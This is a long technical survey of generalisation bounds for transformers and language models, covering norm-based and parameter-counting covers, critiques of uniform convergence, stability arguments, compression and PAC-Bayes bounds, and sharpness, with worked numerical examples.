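Most of the bounds so far use a cover of the parameter set, so they contain a term with p times a logarithm, even if many of the p parameters hardly affect the predictions. But a generalisation bound only requires a cover of the functions that the network can compute. Suppose every f in the class has some f̂ on a finite list with |f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ)| ≤ ε for all n training samples zᵢ. The length of the shortest such list is a covering number of the class on the data. Dudley's integral turns covering numbers into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, which gives a uniform generalisation bound.

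A net in the parameter set can give such a list, as in Shi and Liao's proof. The logarithm of the list's length is then at most p·log(1 + ΛΔ/ε), where Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant. If the weights are small in a suitable norm, there can be a much shorter list whose length hardly depends on p.

### A cover from random sampling

Take the linear predictors ⟨w, x⟩ in d dimensions, where x has length at most 1 and the absolute values of the entries of w sum to at most B. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, build their covers on a lemma that they credit to Maurey. One can prove it by sampling. Draw coordinate j with probability |wⱼ|/B, and record the vector that has ±B in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere, with the sign of wⱼ. (If the probabilities sum to less than 1, record the zero vector the rest of the time.)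 The average of k such draws has mean w, and its expected squared distance from w is at most B²/k. At least one possible outcome must be that close. There are at most (2d + 1)ᵏ outcomes, so k = B²/ε² gives, apart from rounding,

log Cov(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²)·log(2d + 1).

The dimension now appears only inside the logarithm. With a million parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right side is about 1,450, while the volume argument gives 3 million. But the new bound grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so at ε = 0.001 it is 14.5 million, compared with 7.6 million from the volume argument.

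### The two covers inside Dudley's integral

For a parameter cover, Dudley's integral converges, as before. For the norm-based cover, the square root of the metric entropy is v/ε, where v = B·√(log(2d + 1)), and the integral diverges. The chain therefore has to stop at some radius δ. If the functions are at most b in size, the bound is of order

δ + (v/√n)·log(b/δ).

The best choice is δ = v/√n, which gives (v/√n)·(1 + log(b√n/v)). The rate is 1/√n with an extra logarithmic factor, as in the borderline case for offset complexity.

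Chaining matters far more here than for parameter covers, where it only removed ½·log n. A single net of radius ε would give an error of order v/(ε√n) + ε, which is at best of order n^(−1/4).

Trauger and Tewari describe a trade-off in which parameter-counting bounds have the dimensions outside the logarithm and the norms inside, while norm-based bounds have the reverse. A parameter-counting bound therefore barely changes when the norms shrink. They argue that norm-based bounds suit networks with more parameters than samples, and that these bounds can be tighter if stochastic gradient descent tends to find weights with small norms.

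In deep networks the same insensitivity is an advantage, because norm-based bounds usually leave the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants outside the logarithm.

### From a linear map to an attention head

*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022) proved norm-based bounds for softmax transformers. Consider one head whose output is read at a special token h₀. The matrices Q and K only appear as the product U = KᵀQ, since the score of token hⱼ is ⟨hⱼ, Uh₀⟩. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights aⱼ, and the output is V·Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ. Let all tokens have length at most 1, and let ‖·‖ be the operator norm, as before. A cover of the linear map h₀ ↦ Uh₀ gives a cover of the head as follows.

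1. Replace U by a matrix Û from the cover, so that Uh₀ changes by at most u on every training sequence.
2. Each score then changes by at most u, because hⱼ has length at most 1.
3. As in the earlier argument for softmax attention, the absolute changes in the attention weights sum to at most u. (The proofs use the looser value 2u.)
4. The average Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ therefore moves by at most u, and the output by at most ‖V‖·u.

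None of these steps loses a factor that depends on the number of tokens T.

The matrix V needs a cover too. Replacing V changes the output by at most the largest change in Vhⱼ over all tokens. Edelman and colleagues use a covering lemma for linear maps on a fixed list of vectors. If the vectors have length at most 1 and the Euclidean lengths of each matrix's rows sum to at most B, the log-covering number is of order B²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of vectors. The n training sequences contain nT tokens, so this logarithm is log(nT).

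It remains to divide the total error ε between U and V. If covering matrix i to within εᵢ costs Cᵢ/εᵢ², and an error of εᵢ there moves the output by βᵢεᵢ, the cheapest division has a total cost of

(Σ Cᵢ^(1/3)·βᵢ^(2/3))³/ε².

Write ‖·‖₂,₁ for the sum of the row lengths. With the factor 2 from the softmax step, the log-covering number of the head is then of order

(‖V‖₂,₁^(2/3) + (2·‖V‖·‖U‖₂,₁)^(2/3))³·log(nT)/ε².

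So the number of sequences the bound requires grows only logarithmically with their length. Edelman and colleagues connect this with functions that depend on only a few tokens, which a single head can represent with bounded norms. There are at most Tˢ ways to choose s positions in a sequence of length T, and the logarithm of this number is s·log T, so one would expect the number of sequences needed to find the right positions to grow logarithmically with T.

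Without a limit on the norms, the capacity of a head grows with log T. Suppose each token carries one bit, and choose log₂T sequences (ten when T = 1,024) so that the bits at each position, read across the sequences, form a different binary number. A head that can attend to any single position can then label these sequences in every possible way.

### Several layers

For deeper networks, Edelman and colleagues analyse blocks that shorten any token longer than 1 to length 1 and have no residual connections. The proof replaces the layers one at a time, as in the argument of Bai and colleagues. If the activation function has slope at most 1 and W is the matrix that follows it, each later layer can magnify a change by at most

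‖W‖·‖V‖·(1 + 4‖U‖).

This factor is 5 if all three operator norms are 1. In a 12-layer network, a change in the first layer could grow by a factor of 5¹¹, or about 49 million. In a parameter cover, this adds 17.7 to the logarithm for each parameter in that layer. In the norm-based cover, it multiplies the entropy of the first layer by the square of 5¹¹, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and the number of sequences needed for a given guarantee grows by about the same factor.

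### Removing the sequence length

To remove log T, Trauger and Tewari instead bound ‖U‖₁,₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and apply the sampling lemma to the matrix as one long vector. This gives a matrix Û for which U − Û has small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), so (U − Û)h is small for every vector h of length at most 1, whether or not h occurs in the training data. For tokens of dimension D, log(2D² + 1) replaces log(nT).

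For a single layer, they also avoid covering V and the output matrices. A bound on the norm of an outer matrix comes out of the supremum in the Rademacher complexity as a factor. Only U, inside the softmax, needs a cover. With β = ‖U‖₁,₁·√(log(2D² + 1)), the complexity is at most of order

b·[(β/√n)·(1 + log(√n/β)) + √(log(2D)/n)],

where b is the product of the norm limits on the other matrices. Using H heads multiplies the bound by H. Predicting a masked word from a vocabulary of W words multiplies it by about √W, or 224 for 50,000 words.

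A second version keeps the (2,1)-norm and limits the sum of the absolute values of each token's coordinates. (Its statement sums the lengths of columns, which is a mistake. A matrix with a single non-zero column can send one vector to any point of a high-dimensional ball, so the entropy would grow with the dimension. With row lengths the proof works.)

Changing the norms can increase the bound by more than changing the logarithm reduces it. If all entries of a D × D matrix have the same size, its (1,1)-norm is √D times its (2,1)-norm, so the bound grows by a factor of 8 for D = 64. Replacing log(nT) by log(2D² + 1) reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.5 for the 19.2 million sequences of the earlier example and T = 41. The two norms are closer for matrices with few non-zero entries, so the combined change can reduce the bound.

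For the bound to be independent of T, the norms must also stay fixed as T grows. If one token is to receive half of the attention and the other tokens have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by about log(T − 1). The scores lie between −‖U‖ and ‖U‖, so ‖U‖ must be at least ½·log(T − 1), which is 3.5 for 1,000 tokens and 6.9 for a million. When a task requires finding one token among many, ‖U‖ must therefore grow at least logarithmically with T, and the bound depends on T through the norm.

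Trauger and Tewari tested the prediction on sequences of 20 to 200 bits, where the label was the majority among nine fixed positions. For each length, they trained a one-layer transformer with two heads five times on 300 sequences. Neither the sum of the absolute weights nor the generalisation gap showed a trend with length. These results are consistent with their theorem but don't distinguish it from the earlier one, whose √(log(nT)) factor grows by only 12 per cent over this range. Growth that small would be hard to see in the worst gap from five runs.

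### Choosing the norm after training

The norms in both results depend on the coordinates. Rotating the space of tokens, and the matrices with it, leaves a head's behaviour unchanged but can greatly change the sum of the absolute entries. Singular values do not have this problem. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, measure each weight matrix by

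S_q = Σ σᵢ^q,

where the σᵢ are its singular values and q lies between 0 and 2. At q = 2 this is the squared Frobenius norm. At q = 0 they define it as the rank, the number of non-zero singular values.

Their cover combines the two approaches. Choose a threshold τ and split the matrix into the part with singular values above τ and the rest. The first part has rank at most S_q/τ^q, so it has few free parameters, and a parameter-counting cover suits it. The rest has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based cover suits it. For a D × D matrix the two entropies are, up to logarithms,

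D·S_q/τ^q and τ²·D²/ε².

Balancing them gives an entropy that grows like ε^(−2q/(q+2)). The exponent is 0 at q = 0, where the entropy grows only logarithmically, and −1 at q = 2. Dudley's integral therefore converges for every q in this range, whereas it diverges for a purely norm-based cover.

The combination also changes the effect of depth. Let C^L stand for the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The bound on the generalisation gap is a sum over all matrices in all layers, and each contributes

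S_q^(1/(q+2))·(L·C^L)^(q/(q+2))·D^((q+1)/(q+2))·√(log(nT)/n).

With C = 5 and L = 12, C^L contributes a factor of 15,600 at q = 2, 625 at q = 1 and 2.5 at q = 0.1. At q = 0 the factor is 1, and C^L affects the bound only through a logarithm, as in parameter counting.

One can choose q after training, separately for each matrix. The proof uses a union bound to cover a grid of values simultaneously, then rounds each q to the grid. This adds only a term of order L·log(L + log D) to log(1/ξ). The limits on the operator norms must still be fixed in advance.

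Sakai and Imaizumi compare the leading factors of the three bounds under the same constraints, with operator norms of constant size. Each entry below is the factor that multiplies 1/√n, and F is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm.

| Bound | Frobenius norm at most F | Rank at most r | Operator norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | F·C^L·L^(3/2)·√D | C^L·L^(3/2)·√(rD) | C^L·L^(3/2)·D |
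| Trauger and Tewari | F·C^L·L^(3/2)·D | C^L·L^(3/2)·D·√r | C^L·L^(3/2)·D^(3/2) |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √F·C^(L/2)·L·D^(3/4) | √(L·r·D) | √L·D |

The first two rows rely on worst-case inequalities between norms, so the original bounds can be tighter for a particular matrix. The table omits logarithms, which makes the last row look better than it is. At q = 0, the cover of an early layer must be finer by a factor of about C^L, and for C > 1 the logarithm of this factor is L·log C. Restoring it turns √L into L in the last two columns, the same dependence on depth as in the parameter-counting bound of Bai and colleagues.

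Sakai and Imaizumi compared their bound with that of Edelman and colleagues on the trained weights of BERT Miniatures, a set of published language models of different depths and widths. They adapted both bounds to BERT's architecture, computed the leading factor of each from the weights, and divided it by its value for the smallest model in the comparison. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with both depth and width. The comparison covers only growth, and they expect the full bounds to be too large to be informative.

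In every model, q = 0 was the best choice for every matrix, layer and head, so the adaptive bound reduced to counting parameters. For the attention matrices, this is partly because each head has dimension 64, which limits U to rank at most 64. With D = 768, a matrix of this rank has about 94,000 free parameters, nearly as many as the 98,000 entries of the head's Q and K. The feed-forward matrices have no such limit, but their singular values decay slowly, and the penalties for depth and width outweighed any gain from a positive q.

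### Positional encodings and attacks

A positional encoding gives a transformer the position of each token, for example by adding a different vector at each position. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2025) studies a one-layer softmax transformer that learns these vectors, on noiseless in-context linear regression. He and Xing remove the outer matrices as Trauger and Tewari do, but then count parameters.

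They consider both the ordinary (clean) risk and the adversarial risk, in which an attacker may change the inputs in the context and the query by a total Euclidean distance of at most a before the model predicts. The adversarial risk is never lower than the clean one, because the attacker can leave the inputs alone. For inputs with d coordinates, learned encodings add

c·√d/√n to the clean complexity bound, and c·(√d + a)/√n to the adversarial one,

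apart from a factor for the slope of the loss. Here c limits how far the encodings can move the linear rule that the model effectively applies, and He and Xing assume that such a limit exists. They conclude that learned encodings widen the generalisation gap and make models more vulnerable to attack.

These are differences between upper bounds, so they do not prove that the gaps themselves differ by this much. The rest of the bound, which falls as the context grows, has a more serious problem because its proof assumes that two parameter settings are close whenever their effective linear rules are close. In the experiments, that would mean recovering about a million parameters from a rule with five coefficients. This is impossible for any continuous map between spaces of these dimensions, since many different settings must give the same rule.

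In experiments, He and Xing trained models on a fixed set of 309 tasks, to have a training error to compare against, and measured the risk on 9,991 others. Models with learned positional encodings had a larger generalisation gap than models without encodings at every context length, with and without an attack. Rotary encodings, which have no learned parameters, gave about the same gap as no encodings.

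Parameter counting does not explain this, because with 20 examples in the context, the encodings add about 21,500 parameters to a network with 3.2 million, which would raise √p by 0.3 per cent. The magnitude of the encodings may matter more, because He and Xing multiplied their usual starting values by 25 to match the magnitude of the other inputs. A fixed random encoding of the same magnitude would help separate the effect of learning from that of magnitude. The predicted effect of the attack is also small. In the main comparison, a = 0.02 and d = 5, so a adds less than 1 per cent to √d.

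### A worked comparison for one layer

Take a single head with D = 64 in which only U is trainable, so p = 4,096. Tokens have length at most 1, and the prediction is the inner product of Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ with a fixed unit vector, so it lies between −1 and 1. Let the absolute values of the entries of U sum to at most B. By the four steps above, a cover of these matrices in Frobenius norm at radius u is also a cover of the predictions at radius u. The two upper bounds on its logarithm are

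- parameter count: 4,096·log(1 + 2B/u);
- norm: 9.0·B²/u², where 9.0 is log(2·64² + 1).

The table gives the resulting bounds on the Rademacher complexity for n = 1 million sequences, using the explicit constants from Sonoda and colleagues' version of Dudley's theorem. Predictions never exceed 1 in size, so a bound above 1 is useless. The last column uses the smaller cover at each radius, as Dudley's integral allows.

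| B | Parameter count | Norm | Smaller cover at each radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.98 | above 1 | 0.98 |

The norm-based bound is roughly proportional to B, while the parameter-counting bound hardly changes with B. The norm-based cover is smaller than the parameter cover at radii above about 0.022·B and larger below that. With 100 million sequences, the first and last columns fall by a factor of 10. The norm-based bound falls by less because of its extra logarithm, from 0.18 to 0.026 at B = 1 and from 0.98 to 0.18 at B = 10. With this many sequences, parameter counting already gives the smaller bound at B = 5.

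If U has a single non-zero entry of 5, then B = 5 and the head attends to tokens according to one coordinate. If U is the identity matrix, then B = 64 and the head attends to tokens similar to h₀. Applying a random rotation to the token space would typically raise B for the first matrix from 5 to about 200. This makes the norm-based bound useless, even though the head computes the same function of the rotated tokens. The parameter-counting bound stays at 0.77, because the only norm it uses is the Frobenius norm, which is still 5. If we also know that U has rank one, we can write it as 5 times a product of two vectors of length at most 1 and cover the two vectors separately. The log-covering number is then at most 128·log(1 + 20/u), and the bound falls to 0.15 whichever coordinates we use.

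## Whether uniform bounds explain trained transformers

The parameter-counting bound for Bai and colleagues' 12-layer transformer was 15, although the loss cannot exceed 2. A bound this loose can still be useful if it shows how the error scales, for example with the number of samples, but some norm-based bounds do not change in the same way as the true error.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every single image, and stopped when the correct class led all others by a score of at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images. As the number n of training images grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). However, the product of the layers' operator norms grew like n, and the distance of the weights from their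 starting values grew at least like n^0.4. Two published bounds that contain these norms grew like n^0.68. (With larger batches the bounds behaved better.)

A rate of 1/√n assumes that the set of allowed weights stays the same as n grows. Parameter-counting bounds are less sensitive to growth in the weights because the norms are inside a logarithm. If the weight bound B = 10 in the 12-layer example also grew like n^0.4, using 100 times as many sequences would reduce the generalisation bound by a factor of 8 instead of 10. The dependence on depth is harder to interpret than the rate in n, because an upper bound gives a sufficient number of sequences, which may be more than necessary.

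### Where the best two-sided uniform bound is vacuous

One could try to improve a uniform bound by restricting Θ to the parameters that training actually reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which even this fails. The simplest is a linear classifier with more weights than samples. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two parts:

- a signal 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n;
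- noise, consisting of d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/d.

The weights start at zero, and training adds each example's input multiplied by its label y. The signal weights become 2n·u, and the noise weights become the sum of the examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier is right when y times its score is positive. On a new input, the signal contributes exactly 4 to this product. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/d), which is 1 if d = 1,024n. In that case, a mistake requires the noise to be at least four standard deviations below its mean, so the test error is about 1 in 30,000.

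On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the product. This brings the product to about 36, and the training error is zero. If the noise in every training example is reversed while the signal and label stay the same, the product becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. But the reversed dataset has the same distribution as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

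If a uniform bound holds with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is at most ¼, then with probability at least ½ it holds on both the training set and its reversal. The classifier learned from the training set has a population risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the reversal, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only learned classifiers with small test error. In Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, the true gap is at most ε and the best two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε, provided that the number of noise coordinates is at least of order n·log(n/ξ) and n·log(1/ε).

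Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each point was on. Its test error fell roughly like 1/√n as the number of training points n grew from 4,096 to 65,536. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

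These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, which are informative only when n is large compared with p. The results also concern two-sided bounds. The excess risk of an empirical minimiser depends only on how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk, but in these examples the empirical risk exceeds the population risk. A one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated for one direction only, also fail in their examples. Their results don't cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

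### A uniform bound for a surrogate

Setting the noise weights to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier with few parameters and a small uniform bound. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. For a trained model θ̂ and a surrogate Q, they write

R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂) = [R(θ̂) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(θ̂)].

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform bound, and the class has to contain only the possible surrogates.

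Their first application is linear regression with more coefficients than samples. The algorithm picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. Its training error is zero, but under suitable conditions on the inputs its population risk approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value. No uniform bound for a class that contains the learned predictor with probability above ⅔ can converge to 1.5σ² or less. The surrogate is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the noiseless labels exactly. Under the same conditions, the first two brackets tend to zero and the third, the average squared noise, tends to σ², so their sum tends to the correct risk.

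In a second example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of them are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings outside the training set that are the opposite of a training string, with every bit flipped. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, its test error is below 10⁻²⁶, but it almost certainly misclassifies the opposite of every training string. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and averages over all ways of filling them in. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.00001 for k = 30.

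So uniform convergence can still bound part of the generalisation gap. But Negrea and colleagues knew which part of the learned model was noise in both examples, and nobody knows this for a trained transformer. A poor choice of surrogate makes the decomposition useless. For instance, if Q averages over the models learned from all possible training sets, the middle bracket is zero on average, and the last bracket contains the whole original gap.

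### Gradient training and data seen once

The pretraining theorems are about exact empirical minimisers, which gradient training may not find. The uniform bound applies to any network in Θ, however training chose it, but ordinary training does not enforce the limit B on the weight norm.

The assumption that training finds the minimiser matters only when comparing the trained network with a constructed network θ₀. Even then, the trained network only needs a training loss no higher than that of θ₀, and one can measure both losses. In the in-context regression experiments, trained transformers often came close to the estimators that the constructions imitate, so the optimisation error relative to θ₀ was probably small. A uniform bound cannot explain why gradient descent reaches such a low training loss.

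More basically, a uniform bound may not be needed at all when the model sees each sequence only once. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) that large language models usually train for at most one pass over the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the loss on a batch before the model trains on it is in effect an estimate of test loss.

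The parameters θₜ before step t depend only on earlier sequences, so the expected loss on the next batch, given the past, is the population risk R(θₜ). The differences between the observed losses and R(θₜ) are therefore martingale differences, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. In the 12-layer experiment, the last 1,000 steps used 64,000 new sequences, with losses between 0 and 2. Without a covering number or any limit on the weights, the inequality shows that, with probability at least 99 per cent, the average of these losses is within 0.013 of the average population risk of the 1,000 networks.

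The single-pass argument is clearly better for estimating the risk of a finished model. But it has the same limits as a test on held-out data, and it no longer holds once training reuses data, which is common in fine-tuning on small datasets.

### Tasks from another distribution

The guarantees cover new tasks only if those tasks are drawn from the pretraining distribution π. If the test distribution is within δ of π in total variation, the risk for a loss between 0 and C increases by at most Cδ. For tasks that pretraining never covers, δ is 1, so the bound on the increase is C, which is trivial because the loss never exceeds C. Evaluation on held-out data from π has the same limitation, so it is not specific to uniform bounds.

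In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of In-context Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a bound that includes a measure of how much the prompt distribution differs from the training distribution. They also find that prediction errors accumulate from token to token, and that generalisation can collapse if the predicted sequence is too long.

### Algorithmic stability

Stability arguments replace the supremum over Θ with a question about the training algorithm, namely how much the result changes when one sample changes. Replace zᵢ with a new sample from the same distribution, and let θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ be the model trained on the modified set. Since θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ has never seen zᵢ, the expected value of ℓ(θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾; zᵢ) is the expected population risk. Averaging over i gives

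E[R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] = (1/n)·Σ E[ℓ(θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾; zᵢ) − ℓ(θ̂; zᵢ)].

If replacing one sample changes the loss by at most β, the expected gap is at most β.

This works in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Replacing a training example lowers the product at that example from about 36 to about 4, which is still large enough that the classifier almost always gets it right. The right side is therefore about 1 in 30,000, which is also the true gap.

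One of the two kinds of stability for transformers concerns the prompt, with the weights fixed. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Yingcong Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind in its stability argument. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios* (Shen, Wang and Xiang, 2026) uses the similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent to obtain an error of order 1/√N for N examples, which need not be independent and identically distributed but must be well aligned with the query's distribution. In linear regression with independent examples, the excess error of least squares falls faster, like 1/N.

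The other kind concerns the weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues bound the stability of non-linear transformers trained by mini-batch gradient descent in terms of the optimisation settings and the smoothness of the loss. Their analysis therefore applies to the training procedure rather than to an ideal minimiser.

### Compression bounds for language models

The union bound for finite classes gives every model the same margin. One can instead choose a prior P before seeing the data, and allow model h a failure probability of ξ·P(h). For a loss with range C, every model then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

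R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C·√([log(1/P(h)) + log(1/ξ)] / (2n)).

The bound still holds for all models at once, but models with a high prior probability get a smaller margin. If P gives short descriptions high probability, the log(1/P(h)) term in the bracket is about b·log 2 for a model that compresses to b bits. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this by bounding the average risk of a model drawn from a distribution Q. They replace log(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from P.

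A bound for a language model also requires an upper limit on the log-loss. Lotfi and colleagues obtain one by mixing the model's prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that with W possible tokens, no token has a probability below α/W. In 2023 they treated whole documents as samples, and trained GPT-2 in a small random subspace of low-rank weight changes to make it compressible enough. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2.

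*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses tokens as the data points, with a martingale inequality. With 1.2 trillion tokens, storing each weight in about 2 bits compressed the model enough to give a non-vacuous bound. The table shows the bounds in bits per token.

| Model | Sample | Bound | Random guessing |
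|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, uncompressed training | document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, low-rank subspace | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters, 2-bit weights | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters, 2-bit weights | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model has the weaker bound because its description is ten times as long. The square-root factor in the bound is about 0.06 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for the one with 70 billion, and it multiplies a loss range of roughly 15 bits or more.

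Like other martingale bounds, the token bounds limit the expected loss on contexts from the dataset, not on new documents. To see whether this matters, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found that it had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and performance improves with size, so a high correlation is not surprising.

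The comparison with simpler models is more informative. The best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from the last few tokens by counting, was 10.5 bits. The bound rose to 22.4 for chains that used four previous tokens, because the table of counts became too long. A quantised GPT-2 had a bound of 7.9 when it used four previous tokens and 7.6 when it used 1,024. So the guarantee for GPT-2 reflects more than word-pair statistics, though most of it comes from short contexts.

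### From 4 bits per parameter to 1

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the main term with an inequality that takes the variance of the loss into account. Let c be the length of the model's description in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats) divided by the number of training tokens. The gap between the bound and the training loss is then

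c·log W + Σ·√c + √(2c) + the loss from quantisation,

where Σ measures the variation of the loss. In the earlier bound, the factor log W multiplied √c. For W = 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing has a loss of 10.8. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is roughly the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation (compute-optimal training).

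Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, with 4 bits per parameter. The bound improved with model size, but only because its smaller terms shrank. When the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed, c is constant, and so are the two largest terms, c·log W and √(2c). Showing that the whole gap shrinks requires descriptions whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimated such lengths from the training curve, but without an actual code for the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later proved that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, bounds a description length.

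Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, construct a code directly. It describes how to train a student model, and each training step works as follows:

1. The student generates candidate batches of text from a shared random seed.
2. A teacher, which trains on real data, selects one so that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records the position of that batch in the list of candidates.
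4. The student trains on it.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded positions can repeat the training without the teacher. Each position takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to record, so the code is short if the two models nearly agree, however many parameters they have. Finding the positions would take exponentially long, but the bound requires only that the code exists.

For compute-optimal language models, the code uses about 1 bit per parameter, and less as models grow. At 1 bit and W = 50,000, the terms c·log W and √(2c) sum to about 0.64 nats, compared with 2.0 nats at 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues' bound is also tighter than the bound from an idealised 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, and it tightens with scale. When they repeated a dataset of 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass. After that, the description length grew faster than the training loss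 fell.

The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, just as the earlier bounds apply to quantised or low-rank models. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested in 2019 that bounds for modified networks may succeed because the modification removes the noise that makes uniform bounds fail. The language-model results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

Less needs to be described after pretraining, because the pretrained model is fixed before the new data arrive. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore encodes only the change from the pretrained weights. A good prior matters more for prompts. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so the plain union bound gives an error rate a margin of 0.74 with 200 labelled examples and ξ = 0.01. The margin falls to 0.40 if a prior gives the chosen prompt an average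 of 3 nats per token. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors for this reason.

Better inequalities also help. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a bound with a free parameter that can be optimised on the training data without needing another union bound. Even so, the best bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

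### Flat minima

A PAC-Bayes bound can also use the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Let Q be the distribution obtained by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance s² to every weight of θ̂, and let P be the same Gaussian centred at zero. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ̂‖²/(2s²), where ‖θ̂‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the training loss is zero at θ̂, the noise raises its average to about (s²/2) times the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness. Increasing s² therefore lowers the KL divergence but raises the average training loss. In a flat minimum the trace is small, so s² can be large with little increase in the loss.

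Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, apply this to functions of T bits that are weighted sums of ω parities, where each parity depends only on whether the number of ones among k of the bits is even. They construct a small transformer that computes such a function exactly, and show that its sharpness is at most of order ω·k³. They then assume that the trained network also has zero training loss, and that its norm and average sharpness under noise are no larger than the construction's. Under these assumptions, the generalisation bound for the construction also applies to the trained network with noise added.

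For T = 20, ω = 10 and k = 2, the fully proved bound needs about two billion samples to be non-vacuous, but there are only 2²⁰ (about a million) different inputs. A second version replaces the loosest term with a measured value and is non-vacuous at 8,192 samples, less than 1 per cent of the inputs. That value is an estimate from ten random functions per class, not a proved upper limit.

In experiments with 8,192 samples, trained networks had norms and sharpness about 100 times lower than the construction's. This supports the main assumption, although Lintilhac and Shaikh measured the sharpness of the trained networks without noise. As the bound predicts, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with k, and faster still for larger ω.

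They also compare two ways of learning the parity of all T bits. In a single pass, the function has degree T. With chain-of-thought, the model writes down a running parity, and each step combines only two bits. Their error bound then grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. The printed inequality for the single pass is reversed, and since the sharpness bound grows like T³, the single-pass bound actually grows faster than exponentially. The comparison fits the known difficulty of learning parity in one pass, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the error is larger.
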